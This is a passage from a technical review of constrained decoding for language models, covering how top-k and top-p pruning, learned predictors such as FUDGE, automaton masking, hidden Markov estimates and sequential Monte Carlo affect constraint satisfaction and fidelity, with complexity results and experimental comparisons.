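A sampler can lose acceptable texts without reaching a dead end. Suppose that at each step the target distribution g gives 1% of its probability to tokens outside the candidate list. The texts that the sampler can still produce then have only 0.99⁸⁰, or 45%, of g's probability at a length of 80 tokens, and about 0.004% at 1,000. The sampler's total variation distance from g is at least the probability that g gives to the lost texts, however the sampler weights the rest. In the two-token example with k = 2, that distance is at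 least two thirds.

Pruning shifts the probability of the texts it removes mostly to similar texts. If g gives two possible endings of a prefix probabilities of 75% and 25%, and pruning removes the rarer one, the other's probability rises to 100%. The prefix stays as common as before, because the predictor's estimate for it still includes both endings. The outputs can therefore have endings that are too uniform even when their openings look right.

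Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured how often pruning excludes words that people choose. They ran human-written fiction, Wikipedia articles and news through five open models and checked whether each token was among the candidates that pruning kept. Top-k sampling, which keeps the k likeliest tokens, excluded about 18% of the human tokens at k = 10 and about 8% at k = 50. Top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose total probability reaches p, also excluded about 8% at p = 0.9. Exclusions can depend on each other, and the researchers warn against deriving passage-level figures from their token rates. If exclusions were independent, a rate of 8% would leave only 19% of 20-token passages with no excluded tokens.

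In a separate test on GPT-2 models with k = 10, the candidates missed 42.4% of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 12.0% of those in function words, such as "the" and "of". This matters for constraints that require a keyword or topic, which usually depend on content words. However, the people who wrote these texts were not trying to meet a constraint, and a text can satisfy one without matching anything a person wrote. The study measures how much ordinary writing pruning removes, which is relevant to fidelity, but not how often pruning leads to dead ends. FUDGE's 200 candidates would also exclude fewer tokens than the 50 tested here.

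The analysis also supports choosing candidates by a minimum probability, such as 0.0003, instead of keeping a fixed number k. A fixed k keeps the same number of tokens whether the next word is obvious or hundreds of words would fit, while a minimum probability keeps fewer in the first case and more in the second. The minimum-probability rule excluded 4.2% of the human tokens with 91 candidates on average, compared with 8.8% for top-p sampling with 86. It would therefore exclude about half as many human choices while giving a predictor about the same number of prefixes to score. Some tokens still fall below the limit, so dead ends would be less likely but still possible.

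*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a Sudoku experiment that isolates the effect of pruning on a hard constraint. A small network scored the nine digits for every blank cell. A program then kept the k best digits for each cell and searched them, with backtracking, for a grid that obeyed the rules. On 1,000 hard puzzles, it solved 53.3% with k = 2, 53.7% with k = 3, 75.4% with k = 4 and all of them with k = 9, which discards nothing. At each k, the solved puzzles were exactly those whose correct digits had all survived. The search enforced the rules perfectly, so pruning caused every failure. Pruning usually does less harm in text, because a constraint on text tends to have many solutions, while a Sudoku has only one. Still, the jump between k = 3 and k = 4 shows that testing only a few values of k can be misleading, since the results for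 k = 2 and k = 3 alone would suggest that k hardly matters.

### Texts that never end

Pruning can also break the assumption in the exact sampler's proof that every text eventually ends. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov et al., 2020) constructs a model that always ranks the end token last but gives it at least a fixed positive probability. Sampling from all the tokens therefore eventually ends every text, but discarding just the least likely token at each step removes the end token, so the text never ends.

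If the constraint is that the text ends, a perfect predictor returns 1 at every prefix, because the base model is certain to end the text from any point. Reweighting then changes nothing. The sum Sₖ(x) also stays close to 1, so the program detects neither a zero nor a low ratio, and a rule that restarts at dead ends never takes effect.

Welleck and colleagues found that this behaviour is rare when trained models sample at random. With k = 2, two small networks trained on Wikipedia text ran past 1,500 tokens in about 0.01% of cases. But when the most likely token was always chosen (k = 1), the weaker network failed to stop in 12% of cases, and GPT-2 ran past a limit of 500 tokens in 38%. Their simplest fix is to add the end token to the candidates at every step, and they prove that this restores termination for models whose internal states stay bounded. The same idea works for other constraints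 when a token that leads to success is known in advance, such as z in the two-token example, but no such token is known for a property like formality.

Repetition can have a similar effect under top-p sampling. Once a model has repeated a phrase several times, it often gives the next repeated token a probability above p, which leaves that token as the only candidate. Chen and Wang (2026) prove in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that, for any p above one half, a position in the loop locks exactly when this happens, and that sampling from the full distribution never locks. A predictor applied after this pruning has no influence, because the single candidate gets probability 1 whatever its score. If the constraint requires a closing bracket and the loop contains none, the sampler cannot satisfy it.

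To test how firmly loops persist, Chen and Wang gave eleven models inputs containing up to 200 copies of a sentence or a structured line. With p = 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the test items were locked throughout the last ten repetitions. Without pruning, none were. In separate runs to measure how often loops arise under default settings, prompts for structured output led to loops in 21% of texts from Qwen3-4B and 16% from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0% and 7% for prose. Structured output is also where people most often impose exact constraints. FUDGE's own pruning is less prone to this problem because top-k sampling with k of 2 or more always leaves an alternative, though it may not be the token required to meet the constraint.

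Applying the predictor before the top-p cut has a limited effect. Chen and Wang show that a penalty with an upper limit only raises the probability at which a loop locks, and the same calculation applies to reweighting. Suppose the predictor's scores never differ by more than a factor of 90, as in the earlier example with 0.9 and 0.01. With p = 0.9, a repeated token whose odds are at least 9 × 90 = 810 to 1 remains the only candidate even if the predictor reduces its odds by the full factor of 90. After 200 repetitions, the median odds were above about 650 to 1 in ten of the eleven models.

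### Completeness relative to the pruned sampler

Some methods come with a proof that they lose no valid outputs, but the proof may cover only outputs that remain possible after pruning. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes language models write programs with required properties, such as correct use of types. A component called a monitor checks whether a partial program can still become a valid one. The paper proves that if the monitor accepts every partial program that can, the system can return each valid program that the unconstrained model could produce under the same top-k or top-p sampling, and is at least as likely to return it.

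In the two-token example with k = 2, the lemma covers "B z", which the pruned base model writes 6% of the time. It does not cover "A z", which the pruned base model cannot write. The lemma shows that enforcing the constraint loses nothing beyond what pruning has already lost. The monitor has the same mismatch as FUDGE's predictor, since it checks whether any completion exists and ignores which tokens the sampler will keep.

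*ChopChop*'s guarantee comes from a different lemma and a simpler mechanism. The algorithm tests each finished program and returns it only if it passes, so every returned program is valid even if the monitor has failed to reject a prefix that cannot be completed into a valid program. If the algorithm runs out of candidates, it reports that it found nothing. Adding such a test to a pruned sampler therefore guarantees that it never returns a violation, but not that it returns a text.

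## Complexity results: which constraints can be enforced exactly

A sampler with the exact future-satisfaction probability h for every token would need neither a learned predictor nor pruning. Two hardness results show that no efficient method can compute h for every model and every constraint, assuming P ≠ NP. Many common constraints can still be enforced exactly, because a guarantee only requires knowing whether h is zero for each token.

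### A target distribution that no efficient model can match

Kim and colleagues call a left-to-right model efficient if the time it takes to compute next-token probabilities grows at most polynomially with the length of the prefix, as it does for all standard neural language models. Their theorem also requires an efficient check, which decides in polynomial time whether a finished text satisfies the constraint. They prove that if P ≠ NP, then for some efficient base model and some efficient check, no efficient left-to-right model has the same support as the target distribution g. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which it can verify a proposed solution in polynomial time.

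The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain form has a solution. Each text consists of a formula, the sign # and a proposed solution, for example:

x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ x3 ; ¬x1 ∨ ¬x3 # 1 1 0

The formula requires that at least one of three conditions holds (x1 is true, x2 is false, or x3 is true) and that x1 or x3 is false. The proposed solution makes x1 and x2 true and x3 false, which meets both requirements. Making only x2 true, written 0 1 0, would fail the first requirement.

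The base model can write any formula with any proposed solution, and the check accepts a text if the solution is correct. Suppose that some efficient model had exactly the same support as g. A program could then test whether a formula has a solution by multiplying the probabilities that this model assigns to the tokens of the formula and the # that follows it. The product would be positive if a solution exists, because the model could then complete the text correctly, and zero otherwise. The program would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. Since every problem in NP can be translated into 3-SAT, P would equal NP.

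In the same example, h is zero after the # exactly when the formula has no solution, so an efficient predictor that stayed within any finite factor of h at every prefix would also solve 3-SAT. The two bounds that Meng and colleagues proved for NADO assume such a factor, which no efficient predictor can achieve for this model and constraint unless P = NP.

The theorem still allows a program to guarantee valid output, for example by writing only formulas it can solve. But no efficient left-to-right model can produce every valid text and no invalid one. Rejection sampling can, because its running time has no such limit, so Kim and colleagues combine it with a trained approximation of g in their sampler, GUARD.

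Fine-tuning, or further training of the base model, cannot provide a guarantee either, even for easy constraints. Suppose the constraint bans the word "bad". A developer could sample many texts from the base model, delete those that contain "bad" and train the model on the rest. The new model would write "bad" less often. But language models use the softmax function, which gives every token a positive probability, and Kim and colleagues point out that standard fine-tuning never changes this. The fine-tuned model can therefore still write any text that the base model can. Kim and colleagues apply this argument to all methods that rely on fine-tuning alone, including PPO and DPO, two common ways to train models on human preferences.

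### A simple constraint on a difficult model

The difficulty in Kim and colleagues' proof comes from the constraint, whereas Pachet and Roy place it in the model and use one of the simplest possible constraints, that the text must end at exactly length L.

Their construction works as follows for the formula above, which has three variables. The base model writes three random bits, which represent a proposed solution. If the bits satisfy the formula, the model ends the text at the next step. Otherwise it writes one of two filler symbols, chosen at random, and then ends. The constraint is that the text has exactly four tokens, including the end token. The formula has five solutions among the eight possible assignments, so the base model satisfies the constraint with probability Z = 5/8. For a formula with m variables, and a required length of m + 1,

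Z = (number of solutions) / 2^m

Anyone who can compute Z can therefore count the formula's solutions. This counting problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. It is also at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists, since one exists exactly when the count is above zero.

The exact next-token rule needs similar sums at every step. Three of the four assignments that start with 0 satisfy the formula, compared with two of the four that start with 1. Under the exact rule, the first bit is therefore 0 with probability 3/5. With 100 variables, each value of the first bit would leave 2^99 assignments to consider.

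Pachet and Roy extend the result to lines with a fixed number of syllables by giving every token one syllable. The result also applies to filling a gap before a prescribed ending. Finding the single most likely text is NP-hard, so searching for it instead of sampling doesn't avoid the problem. In the construction, the two filler symbols split the probability of each failed assignment, so a failed text is only half as likely as a successful one. Finding the most likely text therefore determines whether the formula has a solution.

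For an ordinary language model, however, the length constraint is easy to enforce. A program can block the end token for the first three steps and force it at the fourth. This wouldn't work in the construction, because the model gives the end token a probability of exactly zero after a failed assignment. A softmax would give it a tiny positive probability, so the program could always force it. Every output would then have the right length, but all eight assignments would be equally common, although three of them should almost never appear. Computing the right proportions would still be #P-hard, because the number of solutions can still be recovered from Z if the added probabilities are small enough. For ordinary models, this result therefore limits fidelity to the model's distribution but doesn't prevent a program from guaranteeing the length.

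### How far the hardness results reach

Both results concern the worst case. They prove that some combinations of model and constraint are hard, but not that any particular language model is hard to combine with a ban on "bad". For that case, Kim and colleagues know of no left-to-right model that matches g and doubt that one exists, but they have no proof.

Pachet and Roy note that language models often miss a metre by one syllable or produce only an approximate rhyme, which they consider consistent with their theorems. But a model that does not estimate h would fail in the same way, so these near misses are weak evidence that the hard cases occur in practice.

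The theorem from Kim and colleagues also depends on P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time, is a stronger assumption and could be false even if P ≠ NP. For example, an algorithm that solved 3-SAT with n variables in 2^√n steps would refute the hypothesis but would not show that P = NP, because 2^√n grows faster than any polynomial.

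Exact sampling is efficient in some cases. If the constraint only specifies how the text begins, the program writes that beginning and the base model continues from there. Exact sampling is also efficient for n-gram models, in which the next token depends only on the last few tokens, if the constraint is, for example, that the text must contain a given word. A program can then group all prefixes into a limited number of cases and compute h once for each. Prefixes can't be grouped this way for neural models, because their next-token probabilities can depend on the whole prefix.

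### Masking with a finite automaton

Checking whether h is zero is often much easier than computing h. An unpruned neural model gives every token a positive probability, so h is zero only if no valid completion exists. Whether one exists depends on the constraint and the remaining length, not on the model.

A finite automaton is a standard way to answer this question. It has a fixed number of states and reads a text one token at a time, and its next state depends only on the current state and the token. The text satisfies the constraint if the automaton ends in an accepting state. For a line of ten syllables, the states could be the counts from 0 to 10, plus one for lines that are too long, if a dictionary gives each word's syllable count. No comparable automaton is known for formality or topic, which is why FUDGE needs a learned predictor for them.

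Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, use a small example that shows both how masking works and how it distorts the output. The base model writes three random bits, and the constraint requires exactly one 1. Three states are enough: no 1 so far, one 1, and more than one. The program works backwards from the end:

1. With no bits left, only the state "one 1" is acceptable.
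2. With one or two bits left, "no 1 so far" and "one 1" can both still lead to success.
3. The state "more than one" can never lead to success.

During generation, the program masks every token that leads to a state from which the constraint cannot be met in the remaining steps. The output then always satisfies the constraint, if a valid text of the required length exists and no separate pruning step has removed the permitted tokens.

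Many masking tools ignore how many steps remain and allow any token that has a valid completion, however long. The proof by Alpay and Senturk therefore covers only texts that the program finishes. A model writing JSON, a common data format, could keep opening permitted brackets and reach the length limit before closing them. Dang and colleagues know of no guarantee that the widely used libraries Outlines and XGrammar, or OpenAI's programming interface, will produce valid output within a token limit.

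In a test of 1,000 tasks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to write a function call in at most 128 tokens. When the program generated 16 texts in parallel for each task, ordinary masking satisfied the constraint 95.4% of the time for JSON and 99.2% for a format similar to Python. Masking that took the token limit into account reached 100% for both. It took 1.10 times as long as unconstrained generation, only slightly longer than ordinary masking, which took 1.08 times as long.

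### The cost in fidelity

In the three-bit example, the valid strings are 001, 010 and 100, and each should have probability 1/3. Masking allows both values for the first bit, so the first bit is 1 half the time. Only 00 can follow a 1, so 100 gets probability 1/2. After a 0, the second bit can again have either value, so 001 and 010 get 1/4 each. The exact rule uses the values of h, which are 1/2 after a 0 and 1/4 after a 1, so it makes the first bit 0 twice as often as 1.

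The distortion grows with length. If 20 random bits must contain exactly one 1, the 1 should appear in each position 5% of the time. Masking puts it in the first position half the time and in the last position about once in 524,000 texts. *The Parser Already Knows* gives an example with 17 valid strings in which one string receives a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17.

A constraint on words can lead to the same problem. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) describes a rule that no word may have more than five letters. Masking lets the model write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" but then blocks the rest of "mortgage", leaving the model no natural way to continue.

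Kim and colleagues tested a similarly crude rule. The small model Gemma-2B writes 30 tokens, and if "amazing" isn't among the first 29, the program forces it as the last. On its own, the model includes the word in about 0.23% of texts, so the program forces it more than 99.7% of the time. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(g‖p) between the target and this sampler was 6.06. For the unmodified base model it is −log 0.0023, or about 6.07. The rule guaranteed the word but, by this measure, brought the output practically no closer to g.

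### Approximate values with exact zeros

Ctrl-G, a method from 2024, keeps the guarantee of masking and adds an estimate of h. It replaces the language model with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text, only to estimate h. At each step, a hidden Markov model is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. It draws a token and then moves to a new state, both with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A developer trains it on texts generated by the language model so that it roughly imitates them.

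Since the hidden state contains everything relevant about the past, a program can compute exactly the probability that a continuation drawn from the hidden Markov model will satisfy the constraint. It works backwards over all pairs of a hidden state and an automaton state, adding up the probabilities of the continuations that end in an accepting state. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the amount of computation as proportional to n·D·H², where n is the length, D the number of transitions in the automaton and H the number of hidden states. Ctrl-G then multiplies the language model's next-token probabilities by the resulting probabilities, as FUDGE multiplies them by its predictor's scores.

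The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the hidden Markov model imitates the language model. But if a prefix has no valid completion, the estimate is exactly zero whatever probabilities the hidden Markov model has learned, because the sum has no terms. A neural classifier like FUDGE's does not guarantee a zero in this case. The sampler also needs a positive estimate for at least one token at each step, and it will have one if the hidden Markov model gives every token sequence a positive probability.

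In the three-bit example, suppose the imitation gives each bit a 0.4 probability of being 1 instead of the correct 0.5. Its estimate is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 after a first 0 and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 after a first 1. The table compares the resulting sampler with one that uses a predictor like FUDGE's, which gives the exact value of h everywhere except at dead ends, where it gives 0.01.

| Sampler | 001 | 010 | 100 | Violations |
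|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |
| Masking | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| Hidden Markov estimate, expecting 40% ones | 22.9% | 34.3% | 42.9% | 0 |
| Exact values, but 0.01 at dead ends | 33.0% | 33.0% | 32.4% | 1.6% |

The last sampler is by far the closest to the target and the only one that violates the constraint. The hidden Markov estimate is somewhat better than masking here, but it would be worse if the imitation predicted only 30% ones. The sampler would then write 100 with probability 53.8%, though it would still never violate the constraint.

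### Guaranteed plans for robots

Yidou-Weng and colleagues apply this method to plans for household robots. A plan must have the right format, and its actions must be possible in the given order. For example, a robot cannot put a plate into a closed dishwasher. A single automaton for both requirements would need about 350 million states for a typical task, and the computation would need 107 terabytes of memory. Their system, Meta-Ctrl, uses one automaton for the tokens and another for whole actions, which reduces the memory to 1.6 gigabytes. The separation is exact as long as each sequence of actions can be written in only one way.

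On 100 tasks from the Watch-And-Help benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B produced only one executable plan and never reached the goal. With Meta-Ctrl, all 100 plans were executable and 47 reached the goal. On a real robot arm, all 60 plans for three tasks were valid, and the arm completed 51 of them. The nine failures came from perception and grasping.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- The plan has a limit of 40 actions. This is generous, since only one of 880 reference plans on the main benchmarks was longer.
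- If the program can prove that no plan meets the constraint, it enforces only the format.
- The guarantee covers the constraint as the developers encoded it. On the BEHAVIOR benchmark, their rules about what can be done with each object wrongly rejected 17% of the reference plans.
- On a real robot, the automaton starts from what the cameras detect, which may be wrong.

A guarantee can also be useless if the constraint is too weak. When the program enforced only the format on 342 tasks in the simulator VirtualHome, 97.3% of the plans ran without errors but only 1.4% reached the goal. The model tended to write the shortest plan that the format allowed. In a related test that asked for subgoals, the only subgoal the model gave for turning on a light was that the person is next to the light, which was already true.

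Yidou-Weng and colleagues also compared estimates of h with the same automata. The uniform model in the table is an untrained hidden Markov model that gives all options equal probability. The figures are the percentage of tasks in which the plan reached the goal.

| Estimate | VirtualHome, actions | VirtualHome, subgoals | BEHAVIOR, actions | BEHAVIOR, subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking only | 81.7 | 88.7 | 33 | 38 |
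| Uniform model | 90.7 | 88.4 | 36 | 41 |
| Trained model | 90.4 | 89.9 | 34 | 36 |

Training did not help in three of the four tests. Yidou-Weng and colleagues attribute this to actions that are rare in the language model's output but necessary for the task. "Sleep" and "plug in" never occurred in about 100 million sampled tokens, so the trained model, unlike the uniform model, gives them almost no probability and penalises the steps that the constraint is meant to enforce.

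Most of the differences between the two are small, and both BEHAVIOR tests had only 100 tasks. Training on more varied samples raised the result for BEHAVIOR subgoals from 36 to 42, slightly above the uniform model, although the rare actions were still missing from the samples. Still, the finding suggests that imitating the base model more closely doesn't always produce more useful output. The target g has the same limitation, because it preserves the base model's preferences among valid texts.

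### Constraints with nested structure

Finite automata cannot handle nesting of unlimited depth, as in most programming languages, because they would need a separate state for every sequence of open brackets. Limiting the depth makes an automaton possible but often far too large. With two kinds of bracket and a depth limit of 20, there are about a million different sequences of 20 open brackets.

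*Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, 2026) avoids this growth for deterministic context-free languages, which include JSON and the syntax of many programming languages. The method uses an automaton with a stack, a list from which the program can remove only the most recent item. For the text to be valid, the automaton must clear the top item within some number of tokens and then clear the rest of the stack in the tokens that remain. The program computes in advance the probability of clearing each item for every possible number of tokens, then combines these values during generation. This takes time polynomial in the length of the text, whereas converting the grammar to a finite automaton can take exponential time. As with Ctrl-G, the probabilities come from a hidden Markov model, so the method assigns exactly zero probability to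 tokens that cannot lead to valid text but only approximates the relative probabilities of the others.

The way a developer writes an automaton can matter as much as the constraint. Dang and colleagues compared deterministic automata, which have one possible next state for each token, with nondeterministic ones, which can have several. For the database language SQL, the token-level nondeterministic automaton had about 32,000 states, but the computer ran out of memory while building the deterministic version. Ctrl-G works only with deterministic automata, while the methods from Dang and colleagues and from Sun and Meel accept both kinds.

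### Correcting the bias of masking

Another approach is to keep the mask and correct its proportions during generation. The correction can use the total probability of the permitted tokens before rescaling, which masking discards at each step. In the three-bit example, this total is 1/2 at both the second and third steps after an initial 1, so the product for the string 100 is 1/4. For 001 and 010, both bits are permitted at the second step and only one at the third, so the product is 1/2. Multiplying each string's probability under masking by its product gives 1/2 × 1/4 for 100 and 1/4 × 1/2 for each of the other two. All three results equal 1/8, so the strings are equally likely again, as they are under g.

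Sequential Monte Carlo applies these weights while the texts are still incomplete. The program writes several texts in parallel, updates their weights after each token and regularly replaces low-weight texts with copies of high-weight ones. The result approaches g as the number of texts grows, but some bias remains when the number is small.

Computing the weights normally requires testing every token in the vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000. Lipkin and colleagues avoid this with a procedure that they call adaptive weighted rejection sampling. The program draws a token from the base model and tests it. If the token is forbidden, the program removes it from the vocabulary and draws again until it finds a permitted one. This gives the same probabilities as masking, usually after two or three tests. To estimate the weight, the program continues from the same reduced vocabulary until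 it finds a permitted token a second time. The estimate is

(1 − ψ) / (n + 1)

where ψ is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first success and n is the number of tokens rejected in both rounds. The estimate is correct on average. After a 1 in the three-bit example, it equals 1 or 1/2 with probability 1/4 each, and 1/4 with probability 1/2. The average is 1/2, as it should be.

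Lipkin and colleagues tested the procedure on five tasks with Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives average accuracy for every task except molecules, where it gives the average similarity of the results to known drugs. The last column gives scores for sequential Monte Carlo with five texts in parallel.

| Task | Base model | Masking probabilities | With weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.0% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
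| JSON documents | 68.3% | 78.1% | 90.3% |
| Describing a goal formally | 3.2% | 18.0% | 52.8% |
| Molecules | 15.0% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| Text patterns | 57.0% | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The weights helped in the first three tasks, where the test accepts some incomplete texts that have no valid completion. For molecules and patterns, the test accepts an incomplete text only if a valid completion exists, and the weights made no clear difference. On the pattern task, drawing and testing tokens was about 50 times as fast as testing the whole vocabulary. The weights also slowed generation, and a JSON document took 10.5 seconds with them and 3.8 seconds without.

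Dang and colleagues combined sequential Monte Carlo with a hidden Markov model to make each text more likely to take a good direction from the start. With eight texts written in parallel, this raised accuracy on database queries from 67.2% with ordinary masking to 69.1%. With only one text, and therefore no correction by weights, it lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 56.2%. Generation took 3 to 10 times as long as without constraints, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model.

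*The Parser Already Knows* presents SHIM, a correction that takes less computation and combines a mask with a predictor similar to FUDGE's. The predictor is a small model trained on 1,000 texts from the base model, each labelled by whether it follows the grammar. It takes as input the candidate token and the information that the masking program already keeps about its position in the grammar. The program multiplies the probabilities of the permitted tokens by the predictor's scores. A forbidden token keeps a probability of zero whatever its score, so an error in the predictor can distort the relative probabilities of the permitted tokens but cannot cause a violation.

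On 14 grammars for logical formulas, SHIM reduced the average divergence from the target from 0.165 with masking to about 0.04. The simpler of its two full versions took 2.5 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for masking, possibly because the corrected texts were shorter. ASAp, an earlier method that learns from failed attempts during sampling, took 16.6 seconds and averaged a divergence of 0.35, although the researchers stopped it after 100 samples per grammar to save time. The evidence for SHIM is weaker on database queries, where the simpler version was closer to the target than masking on three of four examples and further away on the fourth.

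## Experiments on reweighting with a learned predictor

For constraints without a formal definition, such as topic, toxicity or difficulty, only experiments can show how often a sampler with a learned predictor fails. The published results are hard to compare because some studies report the share of texts that satisfy the constraint, others report an average score, and some use the same classifier to guide the sampler and to grade its output.

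### Couplets

Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on three tasks, of which only couplet completion had an exact constraint. The program received the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to write the second. A rule-based checker accepted the new line if it had ten syllables with the stress on every second one, rhymed perfectly with the first line and ended a sentence. The checker looked up stresses and rhymes in a pronouncing dictionary.

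The table compares FUDGE with its base model, GPT-2 Medium, and with two other ways of steering that model. One is PPLM, an earlier method that adjusts the model's internal activations during generation. The other is fine-tuning, for which Yang and Klein trained GPT-2 on texts labelled with their metre, rhyme and sentence endings. Perplexity is higher when another language model gives the text a lower probability.

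| Source of the second line | Passed the checker | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0% | 44 |
| PPLM | 0% | 61 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 21% | 56 |
| FUDGE | 44% | 71 |
| Shakespeare | 45% | 334 |

FUDGE's lead over fine-tuning is far too large to be due to chance, but about 86 of its 154 lines failed. Shakespeare's own score shows how strict the checker is. A fifth of his lines contain a word missing from the dictionary, and he often uses loose rhymes or drops a syllable to fit the metre.

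Yang and Klein print three of the failures. After a first line ending in "me", FUDGE wrote ten syllables ending in "I" and some stray punctuation, although the line already contained "thee", which would have rhymed. Another line, "would you still have loved that child for that? I'm", ends its sentence one syllable too early. In the third failure, the first line ends in "prognosticate", which is not in the dictionary. The checker accepts a rhyme only if the dictionary contains both words, so no second line could have passed. This means h was zero before the first token, and neither the predictor nor pruning caused this failure.

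According to Yang and Klein, most failures involve a missed rhyme, a sentence that doesn't end on the tenth syllable, or a missing word, but they don't say how many there were of each. The examples also don't show which candidates were available at the last step, so a missed rhyme could mean that the predictor scored the rhyming words too low or that none of them was among the 200 most likely tokens.

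Yang and Klein note that a system like Hafez, an earlier poetry generator that rules out any word that breaks the metre or rhyme, could succeed on this task every time. They didn't use such rules because they wanted the same method to work for topic and formality too.

### Topic and formality

In the topic test, each method continued 20 neutral openings, such as "The issue focused on", for each of seven topics. Each method produced three 80-token texts per combination, or 420 in total. Crowd workers then compared FUDGE's texts with those of one other method at a time and marked which were on topic. They marked 78% of FUDGE's texts and 16% of the base model's as on topic in one comparison, and 74% of FUDGE's and 45% of PPLM's in another. Roughly a quarter of FUDGE's texts therefore missed the topic. These are the best satisfaction rates available for this task because the workers' judgement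 was independent of the predictor.

Yang and Klein define "success" in this test as the average number of different words from a held-out list that appear in a text. FUDGE scored 0.59, PPLM 0.48 and the base model 0.22, but a score of 0.59 does not mean that 59% of the texts were on topic. In a preliminary test that counted the given topic words directly, a crude method that repeats those words scored 2.35. The held-out list is also imperfect. It contains each topic word's nearest neighbour in a standard set of word vectors, so the list for space includes "actress", a neighbour of "star".

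The third task was to translate informal Spanish conversations into more formal English. FUDGE raised the average probability of formality, as scored by a classifier, from 0.41 to 0.48 when used with a translation model fine-tuned on such conversations. We can't tell from these averages what share of the translations was formal. The classifier was also only partly independent of FUDGE's predictor, because Yang and Klein trained the two on sentences from the same collection, though the predictor's sentences were about entertainment and music and the classifier's were about family and relationships.

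FUDGE kept the meaning of the original about as well as the translation model alone, with a BLEU score of 22.2 against 22.0. Another system, which translated the text and then rewrote the translation in a formal style, scored 0.97 for formality but only 9.6 for BLEU.

### Changing one setting at a time

Yang and Klein also varied FUDGE's settings on the topic task. The conditioning strength is the number of topic words that the predictor is meant to bring into each text.

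| Setting | Held-out topic words per text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (200 candidates, strength 4) | 0.59 | 40.7 |
| 100 candidates | 0.54 | 48.9 |
| 400 candidates | 0.61 | 49.4 |
| Strength 2 | 0.49 | 38.6 |
| Strength 8 | 0.76 | 56.5 |
| Simpler predictor architecture | 0.62 | 47.8 |

Stronger conditioning clearly produced more topic words, but also made the text less natural. The effect of pruning is much less certain. Yang and Klein give no error bars for the word counts, but if the counts vary about as much as those of random, independent events, the difference between 100 and 400 candidates has a standard error of about 0.05. In that case, the observed difference of 0.07 could easily be due to chance.

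On couplets, the simpler predictor lowered the satisfaction rate from 44% to 39%. This difference of about eight lines out of 154 could be due to chance. The simpler predictor slightly raised the score on the topic task.

These tests don't show how many of FUDGE's failures come from predictor error and how many come from pruning. Yang and Klein did not vary the number of candidates on couplets, the only task with an exact check, and they never ran FUDGE on the whole vocabulary. Far fewer words fit a rhyme than fit a topic, so pruning could affect the results on couplets even if it doesn't affect those on topic.

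### Grammar and difficulty for language learners

Later experiments use newer open models, since reweighting requires access to the probabilities of many candidate tokens. *Grammar Control in Dialogue Response Generation for Language Learning Chatbots* (Glandorf, Cui and colleagues, 2025) adapted FUDGE to make Llama3-8B use particular grammatical forms in conversation. In each of 1,322 test cases, the model had to include one to six forms in its reply, such as a superlative or a negation with "can". The replies contained 43.2% of the requested forms with a prompt alone and 59.3% with reweighting.

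These figures measure the share of required forms that appeared, not the share of replies that contained every required form. When the model had to include six forms, reweighting produced 53.8% of them. If each form succeeded independently at that rate, 2.4% of the replies would contain all six. Success also varied widely between forms. Every method tested produced "would" in reported speech less than 7.9% of the time, while negations with "can" appeared in up to 92.4% of cases.

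The detectors that graded the replies had the same architecture and training sentences as the predictors that guided the model. This can inflate the results, because a sampler can score well with texts that the detector and predictor misjudge in the same way. McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, regraded the replies with a separate language model, GPT-5-nano. The table gives the percentage of requested forms that each evaluator found. The averages cover all five numbers of forms tested.

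| Method | One form: original detectors | One form: GPT-5-nano | Average: original detectors | Average: GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 60.8 | 70.6 | 43.2 | 53.8 |
| Reweighting | 77.9 | 81.6 | 59.3 | 69.1 |
| Fine-tuning and reweighting | 86.7 | 86.5 | 63.7 | 68.5 |

GPT-5-nano found about ten percentage points more forms both with and without reweighting, so the average gain from reweighting fell only slightly, from 16.1 to 15.3 points. The shared design of predictors and detectors therefore does not explain the gain. Combining reweighting with fine-tuning, however, no longer did better than reweighting alone. This may be because Glandorf and colleagues had also used the detectors to select the fine-tuning texts, which gave the combined version two chances to adapt to the detectors' mistakes.

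Even when only one form was requested, reweighting failed in 18.4% of cases, as judged by GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano can misjudge texts. In a related experiment by McCurdy and colleagues, its labels matched those of a second language model on 94.5% of texts.

In *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025) used FUDGE with 50 candidates per step to keep the Japanese of Qwen2.5-72B simple enough for learners. Six university students had a six-turn spoken conversation with each version of the chatbot and reported after every turn whether they had understood it. They reported understanding 39.4% of turns with a basic prompt, 58.3% with a detailed prompt and 83.3% with FUDGE.

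With FUDGE, six of the 36 turns were still too hard. Jin and colleagues point out that a single incomprehensible turn can derail a conversation. If each turn had an independent one-in-six chance of failing, only about a third of six-turn conversations would have no failures.

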